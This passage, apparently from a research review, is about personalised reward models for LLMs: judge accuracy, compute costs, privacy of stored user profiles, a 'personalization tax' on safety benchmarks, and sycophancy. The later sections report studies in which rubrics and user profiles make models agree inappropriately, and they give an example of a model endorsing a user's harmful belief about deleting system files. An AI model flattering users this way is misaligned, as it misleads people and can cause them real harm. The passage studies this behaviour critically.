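| Trained user model | 0.179 | +15.5% | 0.05 seconds |

The judge's pairwise accuracy was 49.9%, no better than chance. But the headline counted as correct in each pair was the one that shared more words with the user's own, and users were not asked which they preferred. The trained model had learned to predict this overlap, while the judge had not. A judge with 4 billion parameters is also a poor proxy for the strongest LLMs.

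A larger GPT model, which scored headlines one at a time, reached 0.144. The paper reports this as 7% worse than random choice, but elsewhere it gives random choice a score of 0.134 in the same kind of test, which would make the GPT model 7% better. Either way, the GPT model's scores barely correlated with overlap (0.10). The comparison is good evidence that a small trained model can learn to imitate a user's wording with little compute, but much weaker evidence about which predictor would choose the answer a user likes best.

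### Running costs and stored data

For best-of-N, writing the candidates can take far longer than scoring them. In *Test-Time Personalization*, a 4-billion-parameter LLM took 1.5 seconds to write a headline, and the reward model took 2.3 milliseconds to score it. Thirty headlines would take 45 seconds one after another, although a server can write many in parallel. The judge's tournament added about as much time as writing one more headline. But Ma, Zhang and Zhao found that scoring the candidates with a larger, 8-billion-parameter reward model took about as much computation as generating them. Their small network avoids most of this computation by reusing the internal representations that the LLM computed while writing, so it only works with LLMs whose internals the developer can access.

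Reinforcement learning requires no extra candidate responses or scoring at request time, but it takes a lot of compute up front, and the developer can't easily undo it if the reward turns out to be wrong.

The two families also differ in what a developer has to keep about its users. A factorized reward model needs only a few weights per user to make predictions, though the developer may want to keep the original comparisons to re-estimate the weights after an update. A context-augmented judge needs readable text about the user every time it runs, and that text may include health problems or political views. If another company runs the judge, the developer has to send it this text with each request. Users can check and correct the text, but anyone who steals it can also read it. Dong and colleagues call for strong safeguards against the misuse of such data.

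### Losses in safety and reasoning

A reward model can become better at predicting one person's choices but worse at recognising safe or correct answers. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that already recognised safe and correct answers well, and trained a separate copy on each user's comparisons. They then tested the copies on RewardBench, a general benchmark of response pairs in chat, reasoning and safety. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%, a drop they call a "personalization tax".

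The loss occurred on their two datasets of simulated users but not on the Reddit summaries, where annotators mostly agreed. Dong and colleagues tested the reward models but did not use them to generate responses, so it is unclear how much less safe an assistant would become. The risk is probably greatest with reinforcement learning, which can train the LLM towards any behaviour the reward model no longer penalises. A developer could reduce this risk by using the personal reward only to choose among responses that have passed a separate safety check.

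A prompted judge avoids this loss because its weights don't change, but it can still make poor choices when the prompt describes a user who wants unsafe or false answers.

### Flattery

Flattery can result from correct predictions, unlike the problems with overrated responses, which come from prediction errors. Suppose Ana believes that deleting her system files will speed up her laptop, and she would prefer an answer that agrees. A predictor is scored as correct if it forecasts that choice, and an LLM that optimises the prediction will tell her to delete the files. Making the predictor more accurate would not help, because it has already predicted her preference correctly.

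Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this tendency in people's choices between responses. In Chatbot Arena data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 28% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 20%. Much of this agreement is harmless because users are often right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap rose from 9 to 23 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, the gap for such claims was slightly negative. A reward model could therefore learn to favor flattery in some situations, depending on whose choices it is trained on.

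Rubrics can have the same effect. The team had an LLM write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, then used a judge with each rubric to train a small Llama model. One rubric penalised responses that "challenge the user's position". The trained models agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics for the opposite values. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Training with a well-meant rubric can therefore increase flattery, but this result doesn't show how often that happens.

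User profiles had the largest effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the simulated user directly before a message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 LLMs. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the LLMs were responding to information about this user. The study tested LLMs as response writers, not as judges. A judge given the same profile might also favour inappropriate agreement, and using its scores as a reward would then reinforce that behaviour.

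Personalisation does not always have this effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked memory profiles to more agreement, but found no increase from user context in GPT 5.1. The paper recommends that personalisation do more than mirror a user's preferences and values. An assistant could use Ana's profile to keep its answer short and still tell her not to delete the files. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of leaving the profile out when a request calls for factual correction.
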